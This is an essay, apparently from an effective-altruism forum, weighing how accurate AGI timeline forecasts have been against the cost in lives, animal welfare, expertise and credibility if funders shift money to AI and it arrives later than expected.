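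Forecasters may have learned from earlier mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two difficult tests and fairly close on two more. On a fifth, which measures hacking skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias in either direction on 34 questions. So AI does not always beat expectations.

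AI progress has come earlier than experts predicted in language and code, but later in physical work. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the years in which AI reached various milestones with the years experts had predicted. AI was writing simple Python programs by 2021, five years ahead of the prediction. Experts had expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but that had not happened when *Asterisk* published the table.

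People who took AI seriously long ago now have a good case that they were right about its importance. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, wrote in 2015 that EA's interest in AI could be a serious wrong turn. Matthews (2026) takes this back completely in *The AI people have been right a lot*, and points out that Wildeford and another forecaster from the same circles, Ajeya Cotra, predicted most of 2025's developments very accurately. Their main error was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn. A 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

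This is useful evidence from someone who had publicly committed to the other side, though Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving and, like Garfinkel, picked the examples after the event. Matthews also concedes that the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, have a poor record. And most of the AI enthusiasts' correct forecasts were about how important AI would become or how it would develop over the following year or two, not about when AGI would arrive.

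Yudkowsky has since made the same charge of bad forecasting against Open Philanthropy and much of EA. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that they expected AI too late and that their timelines controlled where the money went. If that is right, an error about timelines has already misdirected the movement's money, but it was the opposite of the error that critics now fear.

### Where the forecasts stand

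According to Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), timelines shortened sharply in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the second half of the year, timelines became longer than they had been before those models appeared. Researchers had noticed that the new training method used computing power very inefficiently, that much of the improvement came from letting models run for longer on each question, and that models still did not learn on the job as a new employee does.

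In 2026 some of the best-informed people moved their forecast dates closer again. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told an interviewer, "I'm updating nearer and nearer". In November, *Digg* reported that Shane Legg, who co-founded the company, put the chance of a "minimal" AGI before 2028 at about 65%. The table lists these two forecasts with others that Ord collects in Forethought's essay, and shows what each person was forecasting.

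| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Shane Legg (November 2026) | AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | About 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (October 2026) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
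| Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster (2025) | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord (2026) | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI (2025) | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
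| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

Some of the spread comes from the definitions. Legg's threshold is much lower than Ord's, so Legg could be right about 2027 and Ord about 2038. Wording matters even when the same people are forecasting. When the 2023 survey asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, the even-odds date was about seventy years later, at 2116. Forecasts that depend this much on phrasing are not precise.

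Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Erdil and Kokotajlo were both asked in 2023 about AI that could do 99% of remote jobs, and gave very different medians. Their forecasts have since moved closer, Kokotajlo's to later dates and Erdil's to earlier ones. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that need investors to believe in fast progress, which is a reason for caution about their dates, though it hardly applies to Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI.

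The sharpest dispute about method concerned *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Two months later titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, took apart the forecasting models behind it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One model extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of it, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The next takes 5.4, the one after that 4.86, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

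6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length within five years. Starting from tasks that take a second instead of an hour makes little difference, because any extra doublings must fit into the same five years. The conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption that doublings speed up, and titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for it.

Kokotajlo's group accepted some of the criticism and published a rebuilt model with later dates in December 2025. It is less clear how much they had to retract. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's median had once been 2027, but that by the time the group was writing the scenario, the year had become an illustration of how things might go if AI came early. Much of the press still reported it as a prediction. The model was too weak to support any particular date, but its weakness does not show that the date it gave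 was wrong.

When 80,000 Hours moved its forecast for AGI later, it noted that it did not give more than a 50% chance to AGI arriving either before 2030 or between 2030 and 2035. It may therefore have given a large chance to AGI arriving after 2035, while planning mainly for the decade before that.

Some forecasters may be making the same mistake with each revision, as the comparison with Elon Musk suggests. Legg is an exception. In a 2011 interview that later became part of the collection AI Impacts studied, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he has hardly changed that date since. A date that keeps slipping is a warning sign, but forecasters as a group have mostly moved their dates earlier. Between about 2020 and 2025, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about 5.

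### Why passing tests may not bring AGI

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve, but people who predicted human-level AI within a decade or two have so far been too early. Both could be true if the tests measure less than people think.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen errors that Ord often sees in thinking about timelines. One is believing that the current test is the last one. Some of the first AI researchers made this mistake with chess, believing that a machine that played it brilliantly would have captured the core of human thought. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing else. AI goes from weak to near-perfect on test after test, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing exactly on trend, nobody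 knows what length would amount to AGI.

Several other errors on the list also produce dates that are too early:

- **Assuming that inputs keep growing at the same rate.** Part of the growth in computing power came from companies spending more and moving existing chip production over to AI. Neither can continue indefinitely.
- **Assuming that abilities arrive together.** Recent leaps came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and a model can practise millions of times. An AI learning to run a café profitably would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.
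- **Treating AI research as programming, or as a series of small improvements.** If AGI needs new ideas as well, then faster coding will help less than people expect.
- **Confusing intelligence with capability.** A superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, who still lacks the contacts and experience to run a large company. Ord thinks this could add anything from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.
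- **Forecasting what could happen instead of what will.** A scenario can be entirely possible in 2028 and still be unlikely.

Sceptics also make some of the errors on the list, such as dismissing experts who disagree and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord thinks governments, which mostly ignore the possibility of AI arriving soon, are making a bigger mistake than the people who are overconfident about it.

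In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which needs only money and hard work and is fairly predictable, from progress by insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of something unpredictable was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That makes it difficult to argue that AI cannot supply deep ideas, and forecasters who thought AGI was far away for that reason should move to earlier dates. Ord cautioned in July that AI had not shown it could choose which questions are worth asking or invent whole new branches of mathematics. The proof leaves that open, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the question.

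The economy has changed much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. These figures reflect AI that firms had already adopted, so they may be a poor guide to what the next models will do. But they fit the view that useful work depends on many steps and that AI has so far sped up only some of them. This is a reason to expect transformative AI later than AGI, though not a good reason to think that AGI itself is far away.

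### How far the record should move a forecast

The history of AI forecasts gives the most reason to doubt predictions that rest only on people's opinions. If experts in every decade had been equally likely to say "AI within twenty years" however far off it was, hearing them say it again would be no evidence that AI was near. A planner would have to ignore it and look at what AI can do, how quickly it is improving and what might slow it down. Public statements up to about 2012 roughly fit this pattern. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how many years away they thought AI was.

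It can be reasonable to keep forecasting the same wait for AGI, even after earlier forecasts have failed. Suppose AGI had a 3% chance of arriving each year, and nobody could tell which year it would be. A forecaster in 1970, 1990 or 2010 would have been right to give a 50% chance of AGI within about 23 years. The first two forecasts would have pointed to 1993 and 2013, and both dates would have passed without AGI even though the forecaster had made no mistake. More generally, if AGI arrives, whether in 2029 or 2090, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed. We should therefore expect to see a long line of failed forecasts whether AGI is close or far off.

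The measured biases suggest correcting the forecasts by between a few years and two decades. Public statements give dates less than ten years earlier than surveys do, and people working on AGI expect it about twenty years earlier than other AI researchers. Both figures come from old and sparse data, and they overlap, so they should not be added together. More recent evidence favours a smaller correction, because forecasters, including good ones, underestimated what AI would be able to do. Someone who started from the dates that AI company leaders give, around 2028, might reasonably end up with a median in the mid-2030s and a much wider spread. Ord's distribution already allows for this kind of error, so anyone using it would have little reason to change it.

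Critics are right that the dates are contested and that confident predictions of a narrow range of years have a poor record. But that record does not show that short timelines are probably another Population Bomb. Ord's median is twelve years away, yet he still gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and the history of failed predictions is not precise enough to rule that out. On his numbers, a plan that helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years has about a four-in-five chance of being the wrong plan.

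## What people and animals lose if AI takes longer

Donors who give to AI because they expect it soon could have spent the money on something else. If AI takes longer, the good that the money would have done elsewhere is the price of the mistake. For global health, that price in lives is

lives not saved = sum diverted × share that would otherwise have gone to health ÷ marginal cost per life saved

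Suppose donors divert $100 million to AI, and 30% of it would otherwise have gone to health. Health charities then go without $30 million. If it costs $5,000 to save one more life, 6,000 people die whom the money would have saved. If it costs $15,000, the number is 2,000. Other shares give very different answers:

| Share of the $100 million that would have gone to health | Lives not saved at $5,000 each | Lives not saved at $15,000 each |
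|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2,000 | about 670 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 12,000 | 4,000 |

The sum diverted is smaller than the AI budget, because it includes only what donors would have spent elsewhere if they had expected AI to come later. Coefficient Giving judges most of its AI work worth doing even on long timelines. The share of the AI budget that was diverted is the most uncertain number in the estimate, because it depends on what donors would have done with different expectations. It could be anything from zero to more than half, whereas the two costs per life in the table differ by a factor of three.

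### Whether the money would have gone to health

Defenders of the shift can reply that money attracted by AI would never have gone to health. An engineer who got rich at an AI company, and worries about AI because of that job, might otherwise have bought a bigger house or given to a university. Health loses no money when such a donor gives to AI work.

This is probably true of some donors, but not of the largest one. Moore estimates that effective giving organisations moved about $600 million to catastrophic risks in 2025, about $500 million of it from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for malaria nets. Berger and Oehlsen said that one reason Coefficient Giving cut GiveWell's funding in 2023 was that opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks were growing. So for this funder the share is above zero, at least some of the time.

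The share of catastrophic-risk money that would otherwise have gone to global health can be estimated only roughly. Coefficient Giving spent about 35% of its 2025 money on global health. If it would have divided its catastrophic-risk money in the same way, and other donors would have given none of theirs to health, the overall share is five-sixths of 35%, or about 29%. But catastrophic risks took half of Coefficient Giving's budget, and health got 70% of the other half. Using that figure raises the overall share to about 58%. Good Ventures might also have kept the money, in which case health would have lost nothing in 2025. Health might still have lost something later, because the foundation's donors plan to spend nearly all of their fortune within their lifetimes. A share of 30% is a reasonable but rough guess.

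There is little sign that AI has drawn away existing health donors. GiveWell had more than 35,000 donors in 2025, and returning donors gave 77% more than in 2024. They might have given even more without the excitement about AI, but such a large increase would be unlikely if small donors were leaving malaria charities for AI.

The next wave of donors is harder to predict. In Asterisk's July 2026 discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic together have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy. About half belongs to the foundation. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like Coefficient Giving well under half the time.

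Some of this money is already going to health. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that Coefficient Giving now runs separate funds for global health, AI safety and animal welfare that outside donors can join. Anyone choosing between those funds could have given to health, so the reply does not apply to them.

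AI can also bring health charities money they would not otherwise have had. Since October 2026, Coefficient Giving's standard practice has been to donate any shares it receives from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

### What it costs to save one more life

A malaria net costs only about $5, so $5,000 per life can seem like a lot. GiveWell (2021) explained the difference with an example from Guinea, where a donation of $4,500 paid for about 1,000 nets:

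1. People actually used about 795 of the nets, which protected 1,431 people.
2. Without nets, about 12 of those people would have died each year, from malaria or anything else. The nets reduced this to about 11.4.
3. The nets gave protection for 2.1 years on average, so they prevented about 1.3 deaths.
4. GiveWell reduced this to 1.0, because when one donor pays for nets, other funders move some of their money to other programmes.

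If a donor diverts money elsewhere, other funders will probably fill part of the gap, and GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life saved already allows for that.

These numbers involve a lot of judgement. In trials, vitamin A supplements reduced young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it now models. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough".

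GiveWell expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life. Some of the money went to programmes with other aims, so the life-saving programmes cost less than this per life on average. GiveWell would have spent a diverted dollar on the least cost-effective programme it was still willing to fund, not the average one, so the good that dollar would have done depends on GiveWell's funding threshold.

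GiveWell expresses the threshold as a multiple of a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. The benchmark counts only the extra goods and services recipients can buy, not other benefits such as better health. One unit of value means doubling such a person's consumption. A dollar of cash produces about 0.003 units, so a unit costs about $330. A programme rated at 8 times the benchmark produces a unit for about $42, and one rated at 6 times for about $56.

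GiveWell tries to set its threshold so that it can afford everything it finds above it. When it expects more money, it can lower the threshold and fund programmes that do somewhat less good per dollar. Early in 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times, which it estimates may add about $90 million of grants this year. A programme that only just passes the new threshold does three-quarters as much good per dollar as one that only just passed the old one. Coefficient Giving made a bigger change in July, when it halved its threshold for health and wellbeing grants. It will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, up from $50.

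*The Economist* reported in August 2026 that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the next few years. Berger considers this good news, because it would mean that donors had already paid for the cheap ways of saving lives. Diverting money to AI would also do less harm if other donors had already bought the nets. Diverting $30 million would then lead to 2,000 deaths, at $15,000 per life, instead of 6,000.

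The loss from each diverted dollar probably won't fall much below a third of what it was. If $5,000 per life corresponds to a threshold of 8 times GiveWell's benchmark, $15,000 per life corresponds to just under 3 times. GiveWell now rates the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, at three to four times the benchmark, and cash programmes could absorb far more money than nets can. So as long as many people remain poor enough to benefit this much from cash, donors can do about that much good.

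Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding is set to rise by at least $650 million in 2026. If short timelines caused the whole increase and 30% of it ($195 million) would otherwise have gone to health, the loss would be about 39,000 lives at $5,000 per life saved, or 13,000 at $15,000. Both figures are too high, because Coefficient Giving had other reasons to spend more on AI, and GiveWell might not have been able to spend another $195 million well this year.

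### If the new donations do not come

The cost per life will rise to $15,000 only if the new money reaches health charities. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving breaks its forecast of this money into three uncertain numbers: how much some very volatile assets will be worth, how much of that their owners will soon give away, and how much of that will go to health and wellbeing. It thinks the total is as likely to be "low or zero" as much larger than expected.

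The share of their wealth that donors give each year could by itself change the total greatly. If they gave away a tenth of Berger's figure of $400 billion, they would give $40 billion a year. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the *Asterisk* discussion, pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give only about 1% to 1.5% a year, even after much-publicised campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, they would give $4–6 billion a year. Reich worries that many new donors will use donor-advised funds, accounts that provide an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger is less concerned because these funds seem to pay out around 20% a year on average.

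Health funders have been too optimistic about donations before, on a much smaller scale. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from donors other than Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving, it raised $307 million, 27% less.

If the money does not come, GiveWell will have to raise its threshold again. Programmes that save a life for $5,000 will then go unfunded, and each dollar diverted to AI will lead to about three times as many deaths as it would if the unfunded programmes cost $15,000 per life saved.

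This is most likely to happen when AI takes longer than expected. Much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies, whose shares would probably fall if investors decided that transformative AI was decades away. The forum essay *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* warns that effective altruism's two largest funders now depend on the same volatile source of money. (Its author declares a conflict of interest from helping to run a global health fund.) Estimates of the loss from a late arrival should therefore generally use a figure closer to $5,000 than to $15,000. The exception would be if AI companies earned huge profits without building anything transformative, because the donations would then arrive even though the forecasts were wrong.

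### Why later giving cannot make up for it

If AI arrives late, donors could move back to health in the 2030s, but that will be too late for many of the people affected. More than four million young children die in low- and middle-income countries each year, mostly from preventable causes. GiveWell estimates that in the provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where it has supported vaccination programmes, about one unvaccinated child in 13 dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before the age of five. Only about half of the children there get the vaccines they need. A vaccination programme that starts in 2033 can protect children born that year, but not the children born in 2027 who died before they turned five.

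A donor could respond by saving 6,000 extra lives in 2040. That would be excellent, but it would save different children and would not help the families of the first 6,000.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2024) argues that AI makes this distinction more important. If AI will make a $10 billion problem solvable for $5 billion in ten years, a donor should often wait, unless waiting does permanent harm. Cowen concludes that donors need to work out which problems are irreversible. This advice is sensible whenever AI arrives. A donor who pays for vaccines now and puts off what can wait will have done well if AI makes everything cheaper in 2035, and will have much less to regret if it does not.

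Delaying some benefits does less harm. A family that receives a cash grant in 2033 instead of 2027 spends six more years in poverty, but it still gets the money. GiveWell's $10.2 million grant to add iron to flour in India should reach about 30 million people a year, at about 17 cents each. If the programme had started five years later, it could still have reached as many people each year, but there would have been five more years of avoidable anaemia, which saps energy, complicates pregnancies and can impair development. Some of that harm may be permanent for people who were children or pregnant during the delay.

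### What happened when aid stopped

The foreign aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of what happens when health programmes suddenly lose money. The Trump administration froze US foreign aid in early 2025, then dismantled USAID, the agency that delivered most of it. Other governments have also reduced their aid. Berger told Smith that some of USAID's work was "catastrophically cut", and he puts the US cuts at roughly $40 billion a year. That is about forty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

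*Want to help save the most lives possible?*, a guide for donors, cites two estimates of deaths from the collapse of USAID. Brooke Nichols, a Boston University researcher who models infectious diseases, built a running tally that had reached roughly 600,000 deaths by late 2025. She combined the services that programmes used to provide with estimates of how many people would die without them. The other estimate, published by a team of researchers in *The Lancet* in 2025, is a projection of more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of about 8 million to 20 million. The team looked at how death rates in 133 countries and territories had varied with USAID funding between 2001 and 2021, adjusted for other differences between the countries, and projected what would happen if the cuts continued.

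Both estimates come from models, and nobody has counted the deaths directly. The *Lancet* projection has the more serious weakness: it may credit USAID with some of what other donors achieved, because countries that received a lot of USAID money often received help from those donors at the same time. It also assumes that the cuts persist, but their early effects were milder than many had feared. GiveWell at first worried about cuts of 90% to US global health aid, but later cited forecasts of about 50% for the 2026 financial year.

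The size of the projection is at least believable. If the United States withheld $40 billion a year for six years and 14 million people died as a result, that would be about one death for every $17,000 withheld. This is more than three times GiveWell's usual cost per life saved, which is to be expected because much foreign aid has aims other than preventing deaths.

The cuts are an imperfect guide to how people's health suffers when EA donors shift their money to AI. Stop-work orders and frozen payments closed working clinics and interrupted people's treatment, whereas a charity that grows more slowly than it could have does not dismiss trained nurses or leave patients without their medicine. But a child who never receives a bed net is just as exposed to malaria whether a donor cancelled the programme or never funded it.

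The cuts also mean that diverting money from health loses more lives, because they reopened cheap ways to save them. In Somalia, for example, GiveWell recommended a $3 million grant to Concern Worldwide for clinics that had closed or reduced their services after the cuts. It expected the grant to prevent more than 550 deaths, at about $5,500 each. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, raised only $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030. Its chief executive has said that every $1.5 billion it lacks puts 1.1 million lives at risk, or one life for about $1,400. This estimate may be optimistic because the chief executive is trying to raise money, but even at three times the price, Gavi would be as good as most of what GiveWell funds.

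Private donors filled very little of the gap. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million in direct response to the cuts in 2025, about two-thirds of it for malaria. The $53 million was about 0.1 per cent of what the US government had withdrawn.

### Farm animals

The same calculation works for animals, with animals helped in place of lives saved. The best-known programmes are corporate campaigns, in which activists press supermarkets, restaurant chains and food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens or to require better conditions for chickens raised for meat. One promise from a large company can affect millions of birds, so these campaigns appear to cost very little per bird.

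Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. It supposed that each hen's life would be 25% better for two years, which is equivalent to 100 extra years of hen life per dollar. GiveWell's top charity was then saving a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but no good if chickens do not suffer in a way that matters morally.

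A later estimate was much lower. In 2019, Saulius Šimčikas of the research group Rethink Priorities studied the promises that campaigners had won between 2005 and 2018. He calculated that each dollar would affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life, compared with the 400 that Open Philanthropy's figures imply. Using his range in the same calculation reduces the 10,000 to between 225 and 3,000.

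Suppose that 10% of the diverted $100 million would have gone to these campaigns, about the share of its money that Coefficient Giving spent on farm animals in 2025. On Šimčikas's figures, the campaigns would then improve between 90 million and 1.2 billion fewer years of chicken life. The true number could lie outside that range. Some companies break their promises, and others might have changed without a campaign. Activists may also have started with the companies that were easiest to persuade, in which case another dollar would achieve less today.

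How much chickens matter is far more uncertain. Muehlhauser guessed in 2018 that a year of a chicken's life is worth between 0.00005 and 10 years of a human's. A reader of Berger and Oehlsen's post multiplied these by Open Philanthropy's figure of 10,000 and found that the campaigns could be anywhere from half as good as GiveWell's top charities to 100,000 times better. With Šimčikas's lower figures, the range runs from about a hundredth as good to 30,000 times better. The same reader points out that Rethink Priorities has since put the gap between a chicken's best and worst possible years at about a third of a human's. If that is anywhere near right, losing $10 million for hens is much worse than losing $30 million for health, although many people would reject the comparison.

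Delay harms animals too. Laying hens usually live for less than two years, so a campaign that wins in 2032 will do nothing for the hens in cages in 2027. But companies will probably still be buying eggs in 2032, and campaigners can win the same cage-free promise then. A five-year delay therefore means that about five years' worth of hens miss out, but later hens can still benefit.

Animal charities also have fewer other donors to rely on than GiveWell, whose other supporters fund many of its best programmes. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2023 that other donors give so little to farm animal welfare that some of the best opportunities would often get no funding without Open Philanthropy. So if funders move money from both causes to AI, health charities will mostly lose their least cost-effective programmes, while animal charities may lose some of their best.

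## What organisations and careers lose if AI takes longer

If AI takes longer than expected, donors can move money back to other causes within a year or two. Replacing a research team that has broken up takes longer, and so does regaining the trust of people who feel misled. Nobody has a figure for these losses comparable to GiveWell's cost per life saved. The evidence is mostly individual cases, which are a better guide to how long each loss would take to repair than to how large it would be.

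### Expertise

A field loses expertise when experienced people leave faster than it can train new ones. Their papers survive, but much of what they know was never written down, such as which data are unreliable, which officials will help, and which promising ideas someone has already tried. If a small team's specialists all leave for AI work in 2026, someone hired to rebuild the team in 2032 will have to learn these things alone.

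There is little evidence that fields outside AI have lost expertise on a large scale. GiveWell has doubled its research staff, so global health has probably gained expertise. A loss is more plausible in small fields such as nuclear security and food supply after a catastrophe. A forum comment reported that two organisations in such fields, ALLFED and the Cambridge centre, had shrunk, though short timelines may not have been the reason. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its scope, it said there was room for a new organisation to advise on careers in nuclear security and in the parts of biosecurity that have little to do with AI.

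Research fields are slow to build. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of "AI governance". It now has hundreds of practitioners. Services can come back sooner. 80,000 Hours stopped its headhunting programme, which gave employers lists of promising candidates, in January 2021 and restarted it in 2023. By the middle of 2025 the new version had carried out 491 searches, though 80,000 Hours knew of only 24 hires that these had helped to bring about. Rebuilding a field that had lost half its people should take less than the ten years that AI governance needed, because the other half would remain, but it would probably take longer than restarting a headhunting service.

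AI safety could lose expertise too. Ord thinks people in the field underrate work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as doctorates, foundational research and new organisations. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the field may be short of senior researchers because people in it told students in the late 2020s that there was no time for a PhD.

### Careers advice for everyone else

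80,000 Hours' shift to AI left a gap because so many people had come to EA through it. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it had been important in getting them involved, a larger share than for any other source. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a young reader who posts as BiologyTranslated describes finding the site's list of world problems, getting some coaching, and switching from clinical medicine to work on preventing pandemics. BiologyTranslated guesses that they would more likely than not never have got into EA if the site had offered only AI.

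The closest substitute is Probably Good, which advises people across many causes. Coefficient Giving gave it a grant to expand in late 2024, a few months before 80,000 Hours announced its change. Probably Good then rebuilt its advising almost from scratch and hired two advisers, according to its *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next* (2026).

| | 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Probably Good by May 2026 |
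|---|---|---|
| Advising calls | 1,317 | over 500 in about 18 months |
| Clicks on job listings | about 960,000 | over 150,000 a year |
| Newsletter subscribers | about 560,000 | over 13,000 |

So Probably Good has been giving calls at about a quarter of the rate that 80,000 Hours did, and its newsletter has about one subscriber for every 43. It is growing quickly, though. Probably Good's *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reported that its advising capacity had roughly doubled within the year, and it now counts more than 85 people whom it has helped into careers it considers impactful. (It asks people how likely they were to change jobs without its help, but says its methods for measuring this are still a work in progress.)

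The gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because 80,000 Hours' advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI before 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) says that the organisation has grown to 50 staff and planned about 300 advice calls for the first quarter of 2026, which is close to its old pace. Conversations with an experienced adviser have become scarcer for people who want to work on something other than AI.

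People who want to help farm animals have a small specialist adviser, Animal Advocacy Careers. In 2024 it gave more than 100 coaching sessions and helped 26 people into new jobs, and it aimed for 240 sessions in 2025. Over five years it filled 105 roles on a budget of about $950,000. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $1.5 million in 2025, so it can afford to do much more. Another adviser, High Impact Professionals, is smaller still and ran all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It too has a grant from Coefficient Giving, so the funder that has done most to expand AI safety is also paying to fill the gap in careers advice.

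80,000 Hours still offers some of its general advice. It arranged for Penguin Random House to publish a new edition of its career guide in 2026, with updated core ideas and two new chapters on AI, though the guide still focuses on finding a fulfilling career that does a lot of good. In September it opened a free AI career adviser that anyone can use without applying. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) points out that the AI can spend as long with each person as they need and has information on every listing on the job board. Those listings are less help with causes other than AI than they would have been a year earlier, because the board now lists fewer jobs in them.

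BiologyTranslated's main complaint was that 80,000 Hours gave no warning, when a warning might have let other organisations prepare. A reader replied that notice would mostly have made the change less of a shock. But Probably Good needed about 18 months to reach its present size, so even six months' warning could have been useful. If AI takes longer, this loss will probably be among the easiest to repair, because other advisers are already growing. The audience will take longer to win back, since 80,000 Hours spent more than a decade building it.

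### Credibility

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced the change on the movement's forum. One reader feared that if AI levelled off at abilities that were impressive but clearly not transformative, 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years, including the trust it had earned as an adviser on many causes. Staff accepted that its reputation might suffer, but answered that slow progress would be good news for the world and that they did not want to hide their beliefs to look better later. Someone else asked why people worry so much about this and so little about the credit EA would gain from being right.

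EA has already received some of that credit, as Dylan Matthews's change of mind shows. But EA will have only a few years to use its better reputation if AI arrives soon, whereas a damaged reputation could last for most of the time that remains to prepare if AI arrives in 2045. Governments may then ignore a well-founded warning in 2040 because they remember the ones from 2025 that proved wrong.

Ord thinks the damage could begin in 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*. He writes that by 2035, people working on catastrophic risks from AI may have lost much of their influence because so many years will have passed without the change they warned about. He advises them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI takes a long time. 80,000 Hours is somewhat exposed because the first long video on its new YouTube channel was about *AI 2027*. The video had 5.1 million views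 within months, and far fewer people will ever read a footnote about the *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts.

Yarrow Bouchard's essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is about what EA should do after such a failure. Bouchard wrote it late in 2025 and asked readers to keep it until the bubble in AI investment bursts. Bouchard hopes a crash would make people in EA examine how they came to believe that AGI was imminent, as many examined themselves after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Bouchard thinks this self-examination should go deeper, because very few people in EA had any direct connection to FTX, but most have helped, if only slightly, to shape what the movement thinks about AGI.

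Apart from endless postponement, Bouchard fears that people will redescribe a failed prediction as a success. They might say, for instance, that AI would have arrived when predicted if safety advocates hadn't slowed it down. Bouchard sees an early case in Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. When the time came, Amodei said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies, then clarified that it was true of many teams but not everywhere.

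It is less clear that a crash would be good evidence about AGI. In the discussion below the essay, Bouchard argues that it would be, even though investors are betting only on useful office software and customer service, not on AGI. A computer that plays chess well may be nowhere near AGI, but one that cannot play chess is certainly not close. Likewise, Bouchard argues, if AI could not even justify an ordinary technology investment, it would be unlikely to replace human workers soon. This argument is fair if the crash comes because AI turns out not to be useful, but companies can also go bankrupt by borrowing too much or building too early, even when their technology works.

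Bouchard also claimed that AI could do little of practical value. That looks too strong now that Demirer, Musolff and Yang have found a 30% rise in software releases. The advice about how to behave after a mistake does not depend on this claim and would be just as useful if AI disappointed in 2035.

### Whether the political attacks are about timelines

In September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused EA-linked groups of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, says the administration is motivated by fear of losing ground to China and fear that slower AI development could sink the stock market.

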